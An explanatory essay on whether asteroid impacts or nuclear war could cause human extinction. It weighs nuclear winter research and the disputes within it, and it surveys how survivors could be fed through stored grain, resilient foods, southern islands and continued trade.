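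The largest asteroids are the easiest to find. Salotti lists four near-Earth asteroids wider than 10 km: Ganymed (35 km), Don Quixote (18 km), Eros (17 km) and Eric (10.8 km). A formula fitted to the numbers of smaller asteroids predicts five, so few, if any, remain undiscovered. The Space Review's *Why you should care about life beyond Earth* also counts four asteroids big enough to cause a mass extinction, and reports that none is on course to hit Earth. Others could drift into dangerous orbits, but Salotti notes that this generally takes millions of years. Boslough concludes that people don't have to worry about an asteroid of this size wiping them out.

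Comets are the exception, because most long-period comets, which take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun, are too far away to see until they are on their way in. Astronomers discovered comet C/2013 A1 only 21 months before it passed close to Mars in 2014. According to the figures Salotti uses, about six long-period comets wider than 1 km come within three times Earth's distance from the Sun each year. Around one in six of these comes closer to the Sun than Earth does, and each of those has about a 2.4 in a billion chance of hitting Earth as it passes. That works out to one impact about every 400 million years, or a chance of about one in four million per century. Comets 10 km wide are much rarer, so the chance of a Chicxulub-sized comet impact this century is even lower.

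The low chance of a giant impact in the near future badly weakens the impact argument for building an off-world refuge soon, because the refuge cannot improve humanity's odds of survival by more than the chance of the impact. A giant impact is close to certain over hundreds of millions of years, but people living then will have their own telescopes and rockets.

People could also try to push the object off course. Nautilus' *Humans Could Go the Way of the Dinosaurs* (2023) describes several methods, including nuclear explosions and a "gravity tractor", a spacecraft that flies alongside an asteroid and slowly pulls it with its gravity. Only one method has been tested on a real asteroid. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, which is about 170 m wide, and changed its speed by about 2.7 millimeters per second.

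A 10 km asteroid has about 200,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so the same collision would change its speed by only about 13 billionths of a meter per second. Making it miss Earth with ten years' notice would take a change of one or two centimeters per second, or roughly a million collisions like DART's. Nuclear explosives are the only existing tool with enough energy. Boslough thinks a deflection mission would need many years or even decades of preparation. We would have that long for an asteroid on a known orbit but not for a comet.

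Philip Lubin and Alexander Cohen, physicists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, are more optimistic. In *Don't Forget To Look Up* (2022), they calculated that people could break up a 10 km comet found only six months before impact, using nuclear charges inside projectiles that burrow into it. Nobody has tested anything like this in space, so relying on it to work the first time would be unwise.

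### Smaller impacts

Smaller asteroids hit more often, and astronomers have found a smaller share of them. Boslough reports that surveys had already found more than 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids over 1 km wide. For those over 140 m, NASA estimated the share at about 40 percent as of 2025, according to Apocalypse Handbook's *Asteroid impact*, an unsigned online guide. Nautilus put it at less than a third in early 2023, so the search is advancing. NASA is building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to speed it up.

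A 5 km asteroid has an eighth of the energy of a 10 km one like Chicxulub's, but Boslough thinks it would certainly kill billions. He estimates that one strikes about every 30 million years, while Nautilus says every 6 million and adds that it would wipe out humanity. Boslough's rate implies perhaps two such impacts since the dinosaurs died, and the Nautilus rate implies perhaps eleven. None caused a mass extinction, and the ancestors of human beings lived through all of them, which is fairly good evidence that people would survive one too.

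In 2025, Lan Dai and Axel Timmermann of the IBS Center for Climate Physics in South Korea studied a much smaller impact, by an asteroid about 500 m wide. Their example was Bennu, which has a 1-in-2,700 chance of hitting Earth in September 2182. The center's *Scientists simulate asteroid collision effects on climate and plants* reports that they added 100 to 400 million tons of dust to the upper atmosphere in a climate model that also simulated plants, plankton and atmospheric chemistry. The largest amount is about a five-thousandth of the fine dust in the main Chicxulub simulation.

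With 400 million tons of dust, the world cooled by up to 4 °C, rainfall fell by 15 percent and the ozone layer thinned by about 32 percent. Photosynthesis on land and at sea fell by 20 to 30 percent at first, and the disruption lasted three to four years. Land plants took about two years to recover. Plankton recovered in six months and then grew more than usual, because the dust carried iron, which is scarce in parts of the ocean such as the Southern Ocean. Dai suggests that these blooms might make up for some of the lost harvests, though the effect depends on how much iron the asteroid and the ground it hits contain.

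Such an impact could cause a famine, but it wouldn't come close to causing human extinction. It would also be much easier to prevent, since Bennu has only about 25 times the volume of Dimorphos and people have more than 150 years to prepare. Timmermann says asteroids of this size arrive every 100,000 to 200,000 years on average. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so it has probably survived one or more of these impacts, at a time when people couldn't detect asteroids or store grain. The center next plans to simulate how early humans would have coped, using a model that follows individual people as they search for food.

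## Great-power war, nuclear winter and the chance that nobody survives

A war between great powers is far more likely this century than a giant asteroid impact. Two world wars broke out in the last century, and the countries most able to fight a third now have nuclear weapons. Whether such a war could kill everyone depends on how far its effects would spread.

A great-power war fought with conventional weapons would not spread deaths widely enough to kill everyone. World War II killed about 75 million people in six years, including deaths from hunger, disease and massacres, but that was only about 3 percent of the people then alive. A shell or bomb kills people near where it lands, and an army needs factories, fuel and crews to keep firing, so killing gets harder as the warring countries wear each other out. Wars also stop when one side gives up, and nobody has a military reason to hunt down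 people in neutral countries or on remote islands.

Some researchers have tried to use past wars to estimate the risk. Most wars kill relatively few people and a handful kill millions, so the researchers fit a curve to the death tolls and extend it to a war that kills everyone. Stephen Clare's curve put the chance of such a war at about 1 in 10,000 per year. Vasco Grilo combined 111 models and got about 6 in 100 trillion. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a billion because a war that killed everyone would be about 100 times deadlier than any on record, and the data can't show which curve is right at that scale. The curves also don't account for how much harder it would be to reach the last survivors.

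### Blast and fallout

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI's annual count, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles. Of those, 4,012 were on missiles or with aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. Russia and the United States own about 83 percent of the stockpiled warheads. The world total peaked at over 70,000 in the 1980s.

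In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, Jeffrey Ladish calculated how much land nuclear weapons could destroy. He assumed there were 14,000 warheads of one megaton each, far above the real average, and that each would kill everyone in the 155 square kilometers where it would knock down most houses. The total is 2.2 million square kilometers, about 1.5 percent of Earth's land. Ladish thinks an average yield of 100 kilotons (the energy of 100,000 tonnes of TNT) is closer to the truth. With that yield and today's warhead count, the total would be about 400,000 square kilometers, slightly less than the area of California.

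Fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts downwind from an explosion, covers much more ground. Ladish calculated that if all 14,000 warheads went off at ground level, which produces the most fallout, dangerous levels could cover 112 million square kilometers. On his assumptions, fallout could in principle cover three quarters of Earth's 149 million square kilometers of land. He gave the land area as 510 million square kilometers, which is the surface of the whole planet, including the oceans.

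His conclusion still holds, because the assumptions are so extreme. The area under heavy fallout grows roughly in proportion to a weapon's yield, so 100-kiloton warheads would cover about a tenth as much. Armies also prefer to explode weapons in the air over cities, which spreads the blast further and drops little fallout nearby. The radiation from fallout drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so a dose rate that would kill an unsheltered person within hours on the first day is about a thousandth as strong two weeks later. People could wait that long in a basement or a covered trench. Wrecked nuclear power plants would contaminate the ground for much longer, but over a few hundred kilometers at most.

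In published scenarios, a war between the United States and Russia directly kills about 360 million people. That would be the worst event in human history, but most of the world's people would survive the first week.

### From smoke to famine

Nuclear winter is the one effect of nuclear war that might threaten people everywhere. The term refers to the years of cold and dim light that smoke from burning cities could cause. Rain washes out smoke near the ground within a week or so. But if many fires merge into a firestorm, the rising hot air may carry the smoke into the stratosphere, where there is no rain. Black soot there absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which carries the soot higher.

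Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007), in *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, ran the first simulations of nuclear winter with a model that included both the upper atmosphere and the deep ocean. They put 150 teragrams (Tg, or million tonnes) of smoke into the air over the United States and Russia. More than a third of it was still aloft after 4.6 years, whereas the amount of droplets left by a large volcanic eruption declines to the same fraction in about a year.

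The world cooled by 7 to 8 °C on average and was still 4 °C colder after a decade. For comparison, the world was about 5 °C colder at the depth of the last ice age than in recent times. Summers cooled by more than 20 °C over large parts of North America and more than 30 °C over much of Eurasia. In Ukraine the temperature dropped below freezing every night for more than two years. Precipitation decreased by about 45 percent worldwide, and the summer monsoons failed. With 50 Tg of smoke the effects were about half as large, because the first smoke blocks much of the sunlight and leaves less for additional smoke to block.

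Those amounts of smoke were inputs to the simulations, and Robock's team did not calculate how much a war would make. It took 150 Tg from the middle of a range of 20 to 290 Tg published in 1990 and assumed that the whole world arsenal would produce roughly that much.

In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and eight colleagues extended the analysis to food. They fed the simulated weather into models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many calories each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten the stored food. The five smaller scenarios are wars between India and Pakistan. In the largest, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and China is also attacked.

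| Smoke (Tg) | Weapons used on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

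In the largest case, the calories from the world's main crops fell by about 90 percent three to four years after the war. The food available in the second year fell by 99 percent in the United States, Russia, China and France, and by 65 percent in India, which is nearer the equator. Australia was the main exception, because it gets almost half its calories from wheat once trade stops, and its wheat grew about as well as before or better in the model. New Zealand also did better than most countries, though Xia's team expected refugees to arrive in both.

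The team assumed that countries would stop trading food, that people would eat half the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country would feed as many people as it could at 1,911 calories a day and give the rest nothing. Sharing the food equally would be worse. In the 150 Tg case it would starve everyone, because the remaining food comes to about 650 calories a day for each person alive in 2010, little more than half of what a body burns at rest.

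The effect of the trade assumption depends on the size of the war. With 47 Tg of soot or less, the world would still grow enough to feed everyone if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared food across borders, so most of those deaths would come from failure to share. With 150 Tg, perfect sharing would feed roughly 2.3 billion people instead of 1.4 billion, and billions would still starve.

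Other assumptions push the figures in both directions. Xia's team did not let farmers plant hardier crops, move to warmer land or grow food in greenhouses, and it left out foods that need little or no sunlight. But it also left out the loss of fuel, fertilizer and working ports, radioactive contamination, and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground through a damaged ozone layer, all of which would make matters worse. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would lead to thousands of additional skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. The famine would do far more harm than this, and so would the breakdown of trade, power and water supplies. That breakdown could spread far beyond the blast zones even after a limited exchange, according to the Nuclear Threat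 Initiative's white paper *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*.

Xia told Scientific American (*Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*) that the study relies on many simplifications about how the food system would respond. Comparisons with six other crop models suggest that hers, if anything, underestimates the losses. For the 5 Tg war, those models project a harvest loss of about 12 percent in the first year, while hers projects an average loss of 7 percent over five years.

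The 150 Tg war is near the upper end of what present arsenals could do. It puts 4,400 warheads on cities, more than all the world's militaries now have deployed. It also involves less than a tenth of the explosive power that Robock's team assumed in 2007 for the same amount of smoke. The two estimates of how much smoke a megaton makes can't both be right, and this is the most disputed step in the chain.

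### How much smoke would rise

In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, challenged the smoke estimates. They simulated the fireball and the spread of the fire in the 5 Tg war instead of choosing an amount of smoke in advance. Their fires made 3.7 Tg of soot, not much less than Robock had assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where rain soon removed it. The resulting cooling was small and faded within five years. When they put the full 5 Tg high in the atmosphere, they got much the same cooling as Robock.

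The two groups therefore agree about the effects of smoke high in the atmosphere but disagree about whether it would rise that far. In 2019 Robock, Brian Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that Reisner's team had modeled a suburban part of Atlanta, which has far less to burn than the center of an Indian or Pakistani city, so the simulated fire was too weak to become a firestorm. Reisner's team replied with simulations that used more fuel and still found that little soot rose high enough to matter.

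Later work by others suggests that both results are possible. Benjamin Wagman and colleagues (2020), at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons-design laboratory, found that smoke from lightly built areas stayed low and barely affected the climate, but smoke from dense areas rose high enough to cool the planet for several years. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps (2022), at the University of California, Berkeley, found that a firestorm's plume reaches the stratosphere only if water vapor condenses inside it and adds heat, so humidity would matter as well as fuel.

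Real fires give only partial tests of nuclear winter models. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, absorbed sunlight and rose further, as Robock's models predict, and it lasted for months. But those fires carried at most 0.02 Tg of soot that high, less than a hundredth of what the smallest war scenario assumes. The Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 burned for months, but their smoke stayed low. Robock's group thinks this is because the plumes were small and mixed with the surrounding air, unlike the plume from a burning city. Robock and Brian Zambri (2018) looked for the cooling expected after American bombers burned dozens of Japanese cities in 1945, but the temperature records were too noisy to show whether it had happened.

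Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, attributes the dispute partly to who employs the scientists. Those at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, which would make a nuclear first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. Scientists at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt that the cooling would be severe. These institutional interests are real but are a poor guide to who is right. Robock's 2007 paper ends with a call for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, so his side has policy goals as well, and Wagman's result from the Livermore weapons laboratory supports parts of both positions.

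Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review the question, but the resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not settle it. The committee did no modeling of its own, excluded fallout as instructed, and did not estimate the effects of any particular war. It proposed four more realistic wars for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and noted that countries would be more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them. It found the most uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how societies would respond. Nobody has good data on how much there is to burn in modern cities, or on whether rubble burns like standing buildings.

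*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026), in the August issue of *Physics Today*, replies to the report. Robock and colleagues take the report as confirmation that smoke in the stratosphere would cause a nuclear winter, and argue that the remaining task is to model the consequences better. They now put famine deaths in the largest case at about 6 billion, and say the models probably underestimate the harm because they leave so much out. Their account of the report is fair but incomplete, because the dispute is over how much smoke would reach the stratosphere. They acknowledge this by listing the behavior of fuel and fire in bombed cities as a key unknown.

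They also say that the main American federal agencies offer no money for this research. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to set up an expert panel on the effects of nuclear war, which will publish the next large assessment in 2027. It will be the first UN study of the subject in more than 35 years. Meanwhile, scientists are still meeting to discuss the evidence. A meeting in Stockholm in June led to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an organization of scientists who work on disarmament.

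### The chance of extinction

If Reisner is right, there would hardly be a nuclear winter, so it could not cause extinction. Extinction is harder to rule out if Robock and Xia are right and 150 Tg of smoke reaches the stratosphere.

Luke Oman, Robock's co-author on the 2007 paper, told Carl Shulman that he estimated the chance of nobody surviving the nuclear winter it describes at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Ladish finds that range quite plausible. Oman also asked two colleagues, who said "very close to 0" and "very low probability".

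He reasoned mainly from the eruption of Toba, a volcano in Indonesia, about 70,000 years ago, which was one of the largest known. He thought it might have cooled the world about as much and for about as long as a 150 Tg war. Humans survived it with stone tools, and their ancestors must have survived many similar events over tens of millions of years. He expected survivors of a nuclear winter to live on fish and on less productive farming without fuel or fertilizer.

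Oman also thought humanity's survival would depend on the Southern Hemisphere, since extinction would require everyone in both hemispheres to die. The war would put its smoke into the air over the north, so places such as New Zealand would cool less. He gave the north a 20 to 30 percent chance of a climate materially worse than Toba's, and the south a 1 to 5 percent chance.

The weak point is Toba, as Oman told Shulman. Later studies suggested that the eruption cooled the climate less than Oman had assumed. If it still nearly wiped people out, as some researchers have argued, then people are more fragile than he supposed and his estimate is too low. If it did them little harm, it is only weak evidence about whether they would survive something colder. Reasoning from our ancestors' survival is also biased, because nobody would be here to do it if they had died out.

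Xia's results give a separate reason to expect survivors. Even in the 150 Tg case, about 1.4 billion people have enough food at the end of the second year. The true number could be far smaller, because harvests are worse in the third and fourth years and the model leaves out wars over food and the collapse of governments. But even if only one in a thousand of them lived through the following decade, more than a million people would survive, many of them in the places with the mildest weather.

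Steven Starr, a senior scientist at Physicians for Social Responsibility, is much more pessimistic in *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, an article published by the Federation of American Scientists. He predicts a mass extinction like the one that killed off the dinosaurs, in which most people and large animals would starve during a decade without growing seasons. He doubts that the few survivors could last in a radioactive, toxic environment.

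Starr's own figures don't support the comparison with the dinosaurs. He writes that smoke would block up to 70 percent of sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere and 35 percent in the Southern, which leaves enough light for plants to grow wherever it is warm enough. The growth of new plant matter in the oceans falls by 37 percent in Xia's 150 Tg case, compared with 99.5 percent in the simulation of the Chicxulub impact by Ying's team. The poisons Starr describes would also be worst in the countries that had fought. He relies on the same climate study that Oman helped to write, so they disagree about whether people would survive the change in climate, not about the change itself. Starr grants that it is "debatable" whether anyone would survive.

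According to FAS's *Global Risk*, the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had helped to discover nuclear winter, believed it could end the human species. Sagan (1983) complained that policymakers dismissed talk of extinction as alarmist, although many of the physicists who had built nuclear weapons gave similar warnings. But he was writing when the superpowers had several times as many warheads as the world has now, and when the longest climate simulation of a nuclear war covered little more than a year.

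Ladish puts the chance of extinction from a full-scale war, with every warhead used, at under 1 percent, for three reasons. He thinks people would survive even the nuclear winter Robock describes, he finds Reisner's case for less smoke more convincing than Robock's, and he expects war planners who know about nuclear winter to avoid burning cities. The first reason is the strongest because it holds whether Robock or Reisner is right about the smoke. The third is weak because war plans are secret, Ladish says that American plans do target cities in some circumstances, and a government that is losing a nuclear war may not stick to its plan.

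Grilo's estimate is much lower, at about 6 in a trillion per year. He assumed that if food production fell below what people need, the chance of extinction would be one in a million, because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. A reader objected that this lifespan reflects typical years, not a year of worldwide famine. The objection seems right, and it removes the basis for one of the most important numbers in the calculation.

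A more general problem with figures this small is that a modest chance that they are far too low can matter more than the figures themselves. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that Grilo is right, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the true risk is 1 in 100,000 per year. Their overall estimate should then be about one in a million per year. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave an average risk of about 3.6 in a million per year up to 2050, roughly 600,000 times higher than Grilo's. He replies that a danger isn't likely just because it is hard to model. That is true, but the difficulty does limit how confident anyone can be that the danger is absent.

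The same reasoning applies to Oman's estimate. If there is even a 1 in 10 chance that he has misjudged how people would cope, and that the real risk of extinction in a 150 Tg war is 1 in 100, the average risk rises to about 1 in 1,000. That seems a more reasonable figure for the worst case than either end of his range. With a 10 percent chance of such a war this century, a high estimate given the doubts about the smoke, the risk of extinction from it would be about 1 in 10,000. This is a rough guess, but it is far above the risk from a giant asteroid or comet over the same period. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 scholarly review, likewise concludes that nuclear war appears unlikely to cause extinction directly.

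Shulman agrees, but thinks most of the danger is indirect. A war that ruined the nuclear powers could wreck international cooperation, leave a dictatorship dominant, or lead a desperate government to release biological weapons. These indirect risks are harder to estimate, and some could threaten people in the far south whom the smoke would spare.

All of these estimates are for arsenals of roughly the present size. When Shulman asked Oman about arsenals 100 times larger, Oman agreed that the increase would make a difference, but he expected the harm to grow much more slowly than the number of warheads because there are only so many cities to burn. He thought the spread of smoke into the Southern Hemisphere would matter more than the total. Ladish also thinks extinction could become more likely if countries deployed many more weapons or changed their designs.

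No country is close to a hundredfold increase, but the long decline is ending. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts about 130 more warheads in military stockpiles than a year earlier. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. China has about 620 warheads and may pass 1,000 by 2030, still only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile. An off-world refuge would take decades to build, so the arsenals it would have to protect against may be quite different from today's.

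## How survivors could eat while harvests fail

Grain already in silos, warehouses and ships would feed most survivors through the first years of cold or darkness. On December 4, 2026, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization forecast that world cereal stocks would reach a record 979.9 million tonnes at the end of the current season, according to the Russian news agency PRIME.

A kilogram of grain contains about 3,500 kilocalories and a person needs about 2,100 a day, so a day's ration is 600 grams. Eight billion people would eat 4.8 million tonnes a day and empty the stores in 204 days. FAO expects the world to use cereals at a rate of 2,974 million tonnes a year this season, and at that rate the same grain would last only 120 days. Shulman's 2012 estimate of 80 days also used total consumption, but stocks were much smaller then.

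The gap between 120 and 204 days is mostly grain that is fed to animals or made into fuel. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to feed people after a catastrophe. Most of the team works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies the problem. They report that animals eat 36 percent of the calories in the world's crops and that another 9 percent go to biofuel and other uses. Chickens need about eight calories of feed to produce one calorie of food, and cattle need more than 30, so people would get much more food by eating the grain themselves.

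Fires would burn some of the grain, and damp grain goes moldy when the power for ventilation fails, though cold slows mold and insects. Much of the grain would also be far from the people who needed it. US government estimates have for years put about half of the world's grain stocks in China. FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) attributes much of this year's increase in stocks to wheat piling up in Russia and Ukraine, which are having trouble exporting it.

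If fire and looting destroy half of the grain, half of the rest is out of reach, and a fifth of the reachable grain spoils, one fifth of the original grain is left. The last column is based on a loss of 99 percent, which might follow worldwide fires.

| People eating | All the grain | One fifth of it | One hundredth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 204 days | 41 days | 2 days |
| 800 million | 5.6 years | 13 months | 20 days |
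| 80 million | 56 years | 11 years | 204 days |

The longest times are theoretical, since grain rarely keeps for decades outside cold, dry storage. The table also leaves out the food eaten by people who later starve. If 7.2 billion people ate full rations for a month before losing access to food, they would use up about 13 percent of the stock.

A famine can kill billions without coming close to extinction, because hunger would wipe out humanity only if no place with survivors had enough food for even a few thousand people. One person needs about 660 kg of grain for three years, so a thousand people need 660 tonnes, or about 25 truckloads. A single bulk carrier with 60,000 tonnes could feed 90,000 people for that long, and one ten-thousandth of the world's grain stock would feed about 150,000.

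People living on grain alone would get scurvy within months from lack of vitamin C. But beans and grain produce vitamin C as they sprout, even in the dark. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Pham and colleagues (2022) looked for balanced diets built from emergency foods and concluded that a suitable mix could meet dietary guidelines.

### Growing food in dim light

After a war that put 150 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, plants could still grow wherever it was warm enough, though harvests would be about a tenth of normal in the worst years. In *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) modeled possible responses. García Martínez and colleagues report from that work that food supply would rise from 15 percent of what the world needs to 51 percent, even without unusual foods, if people quickly stopped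 using crops for animal feed and biofuel, rationed food, managed stocks well and wasted less. But the model was a linear optimization, which finds the best possible use of the available resources, so real governments would do worse.

Farmers could also plant hardier varieties. Mulhollem's *Simulating the unthinkable* describes a study by Yuning Shi's team at Penn State, which simulated maize at 38,572 locations. In the 150 Tg war the harvest fell by 80 percent, or by 87 percent once the team added damage from ultraviolet light, which would peak six to eight years after the war. Switching to varieties that mature faster in the cold raised output by 10 percent compared with no adaptation. Because the harvest had already fallen to a fifth of normal, that gain is only about 2 percent of a normal harvest. Moving different crops to warmer regions might achieve more, but in either case farmers would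 need the right seed within months, and hardly anyone stores enough of it. Shi's team suggests preparing kits of suitable seed for each region, though Shi thinks international planning for this is unlikely.

Greenhouses are slower to build but could eventually supply more food. Kyle Alvarado and colleagues (2020) designed simple greenhouses made of timber, nails and plastic film, and found that the world's capacity to make the film would limit how fast people could build them. On their schedule, greenhouses would meet 36 percent of the world's food needs by the end of the first year and 100 percent after 30 months.

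Seaweed might be faster still. In 2024 Florian Jehn, an ALLFED researcher, and colleagues simulated growing a fast-growing red seaweed in the oceans after a 150 Tg war. In the simulation it grew well in the tropics, and better after larger wars, because colder surface water mixes more with the water below, which brings up nutrients. Within 9 to 14 months, farms could produce the equivalent of 45 percent of the world's food demand. People could eat only part of that because of the iodine it contains, and the rest would go to animal feed and fuel. The farms would need boats, anchors and an enormous amount of rope.

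All of these plans assume that factories still work, but the war that made the smoke would have destroyed many of them. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2024) estimated that without synthetic fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation pumps or machinery, yields in a normal climate would fall by 35 percent for rice, 37 percent for wheat, 41 percent for soybeans and 48 percent for maize. Even these figures assume that people could make and distribute enough hand tools and animal-drawn plows. For survivors without industry, Moersdorf's team suggests seaweed, which grows with little technology, and leaf protein, which a village can make by crushing leaves and heating the juice until the protein curdles.

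Nobody has tested any of this at scale. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a submission to the UN panel on the effects of nuclear war, points out that crop models are not calibrated for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Researchers at Penn State and ALLFED are now growing plants under a simulation of that light. Nearly all the optimistic estimates come from ALLFED or its collaborators, who want governments to invest in these foods. They may well be right about what is physically possible, but I would treat their schedules as the fastest that a well-organized world could manage.

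### Eating in the dark

A repeat of the Chicxulub impact would be much harder to survive, because greenhouses, seaweed and hardy crops all fail when there is almost no light for 20 months. People would have to live on stored food, dead plants and animals, or food made in factories without plants.

Cold would at least preserve meat. The world has about 1.5 billion cattle, and if people slaughtered and froze them all, the meat would add roughly an eighth to the calories in the grain stores. Cattle, sheep and goats can also digest straw and dead grass, so some could live on any that had not burned.

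Dead wood is the largest reserve. The Baja California tree trunks that charred on the day of the Chicxulub impact were still sound inside, so even burned forests would hold plenty of it. Mushrooms can grow on it in the dark, but they are mostly water, so a person would need about 7 kg of fresh mushrooms a day to get 2,100 kilocalories. Growing that much takes at least 7 kg of dry wood, even with good techniques. Mushrooms are therefore a useful supplement for a small group but a poor staple. Oyster mushrooms on sawdust or straw are ready in a few weeks, while shiitake on logs take six months or more. Growers also need a starter culture and a room above freezing.

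Turning the wood into sugar yields about four times as many calories. Wood is a little under half cellulose, a chain of sugar molecules that people cannot digest but that acids or enzymes can break apart. A tonne of dry wood gives roughly 300 kg of sugar, so about 1.8 kg of wood would supply a day's calories. The Soviet Union ran dozens of factories that did this with dilute acid, mostly to feed yeast. James Throup and colleagues (2022) proposed converting paper mills, which already separate cellulose from wood. The world makes about 190 million tonnes of wood pulp a year, and turning three quarters of that weight into sugar would cover the calories of about 700 million people, though they would still need protein and fat.

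Bacteria that live on methane, the main component of natural gas, could supply protein. Companies already grow them in tanks and dry them into a powder for animal feed. *Methane Single Cell Protein* (2022) estimates that factories could meet the world's protein needs in 2.5 to 4.5 years, at a retail price of $3 to $5 per dry kilogram, mostly with gas that producers now burn off, vent or pump back underground. Factories can also make fat from fossil fuels, as Germany did with coal during the Second World War. García Martínez, Behr and Denkenberger (2024) conclude in *Food Without Agriculture* that fermentation and chemical synthesis could together provide every essential nutrient without farming.

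The 2.5 years for protein is longer than the darkness would last, although far fewer people would need food by then. The larger problem is that bacterial tanks, gas pipelines and sugar mills need power, spare parts and trained staff, and the impact might have burned most of the cities that supply them. Growing crops under lamps has the same problem. At 2 to 3 percent efficiency, feeding one person takes about 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, more than three American homes use. A community beside an undamaged hydroelectric dam might feed a few thousand people that way, if it already had the lamps.

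The productive ways to make food without normal harvests mostly need industry that the impact would have wrecked, and the simple ones feed few people. After another impact like Chicxulub, people who survived the heat would depend mainly on food stored nearby for the first two years. That would be a disaster for a population of millions, but the stored food could be enough for scattered groups of hundreds or thousands.

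### Why islands do well

Survivors' access to food would also depend on where they live. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter* (2023), by the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, compared 38 island countries, first on whether they could feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter, then on 13 factors, including energy, manufacturing, health and the likely change in climate. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu came out best.

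Most of the smoke would start in the north, far from the southern islands, and the ocean around the islands would lose heat slowly, which would limit the cooling on land. Australia and New Zealand grow far more food than they eat. Wilson, Marnie Prickett and Boyd (2023) calculated that New Zealand's main food exports contain 3.9 times the energy its people consume. In their worst case, a 61 percent fall in output would still leave 1.5 times what New Zealanders need.

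That margin depends on imports. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now buys all of its refined fuel abroad. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues estimated in another 2023 study that the country's stored diesel would run out within weeks at normal rates, and within months under strict rationing. Its farms also rely on imported phosphate. If losing fuel and fertilizer cut output by a further 40 percent, about the loss Moersdorf's team found for staple crops, the 1.5 would fall to 0.9. New Zealanders would still have the food they now grow for themselves, so they probably wouldn't starve, but the surplus would be much smaller.

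The diesel problem seems solvable. The same study found that growing enough wheat for the whole country could take as little as 5.4 million liters of diesel a year, a tiny share of what New Zealand burns now. Farmers could grow oilseed crops to make that much fuel. But most of the country's farmland is pasture for dairy cows and sheep, and switching to wheat would require seed, machinery and a plan, preferably in place before the war.

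Refugees and attacks are harder to plan for. People with ships would head for the places with food, as Xia's team expected. Australia might also be a target, because it is a close American ally and hosts important US military facilities. New Zealand has kept out nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships since the 1980s and seems a less likely target. A large number of refugees could turn a food surplus into a shortage, but that would be much more likely to lower the islanders' standard of living, and perhaps bring down their government, than to kill everyone.

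Boyd and Wilson looked only at islands, which makes survival seem to depend on fewer places than it does. García Martínez and colleagues list Uruguay with Australia and New Zealand as countries that might feed themselves after a 150 Tg war even without diverting animal feed to people. Argentina could feed almost four times its population if it stopped using crops for meat and fuel. Brazil, Paraguay and Guyana also appear able to feed many times their populations. The South American countries are close together but thousands of kilometers from Australia and New Zealand, so a single bad government or invasion is unlikely to ruin them all.

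An island would offer much less protection from a giant impact. The darkness would be the same everywhere, and tsunamis would flood the coasts where most islanders live.

### Fighting over food

The most serious objection to these calculations is that people might not share the food, or might destroy it. Famines often kill people while there is food nearby. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5 percent below its average for the previous five years, yet two to three million people died, largely because rural laborers could no longer afford rice.

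Governments can also turn a small shortage into a large one. In 2007 and 2008, several countries banned rice exports to protect their own supplies, and the world price roughly tripled without a major harvest failure. Jehn cites that crisis as a small version of what might follow a nuclear war. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) modeled the food trade as a network and found that it copes with minor disruptions but is vulnerable to major ones. Jehn thinks people could make enough food in a nuclear winter with current technology, and that the real obstacle is maintaining trade and cooperation. He adds that research on how to do that has barely begun.

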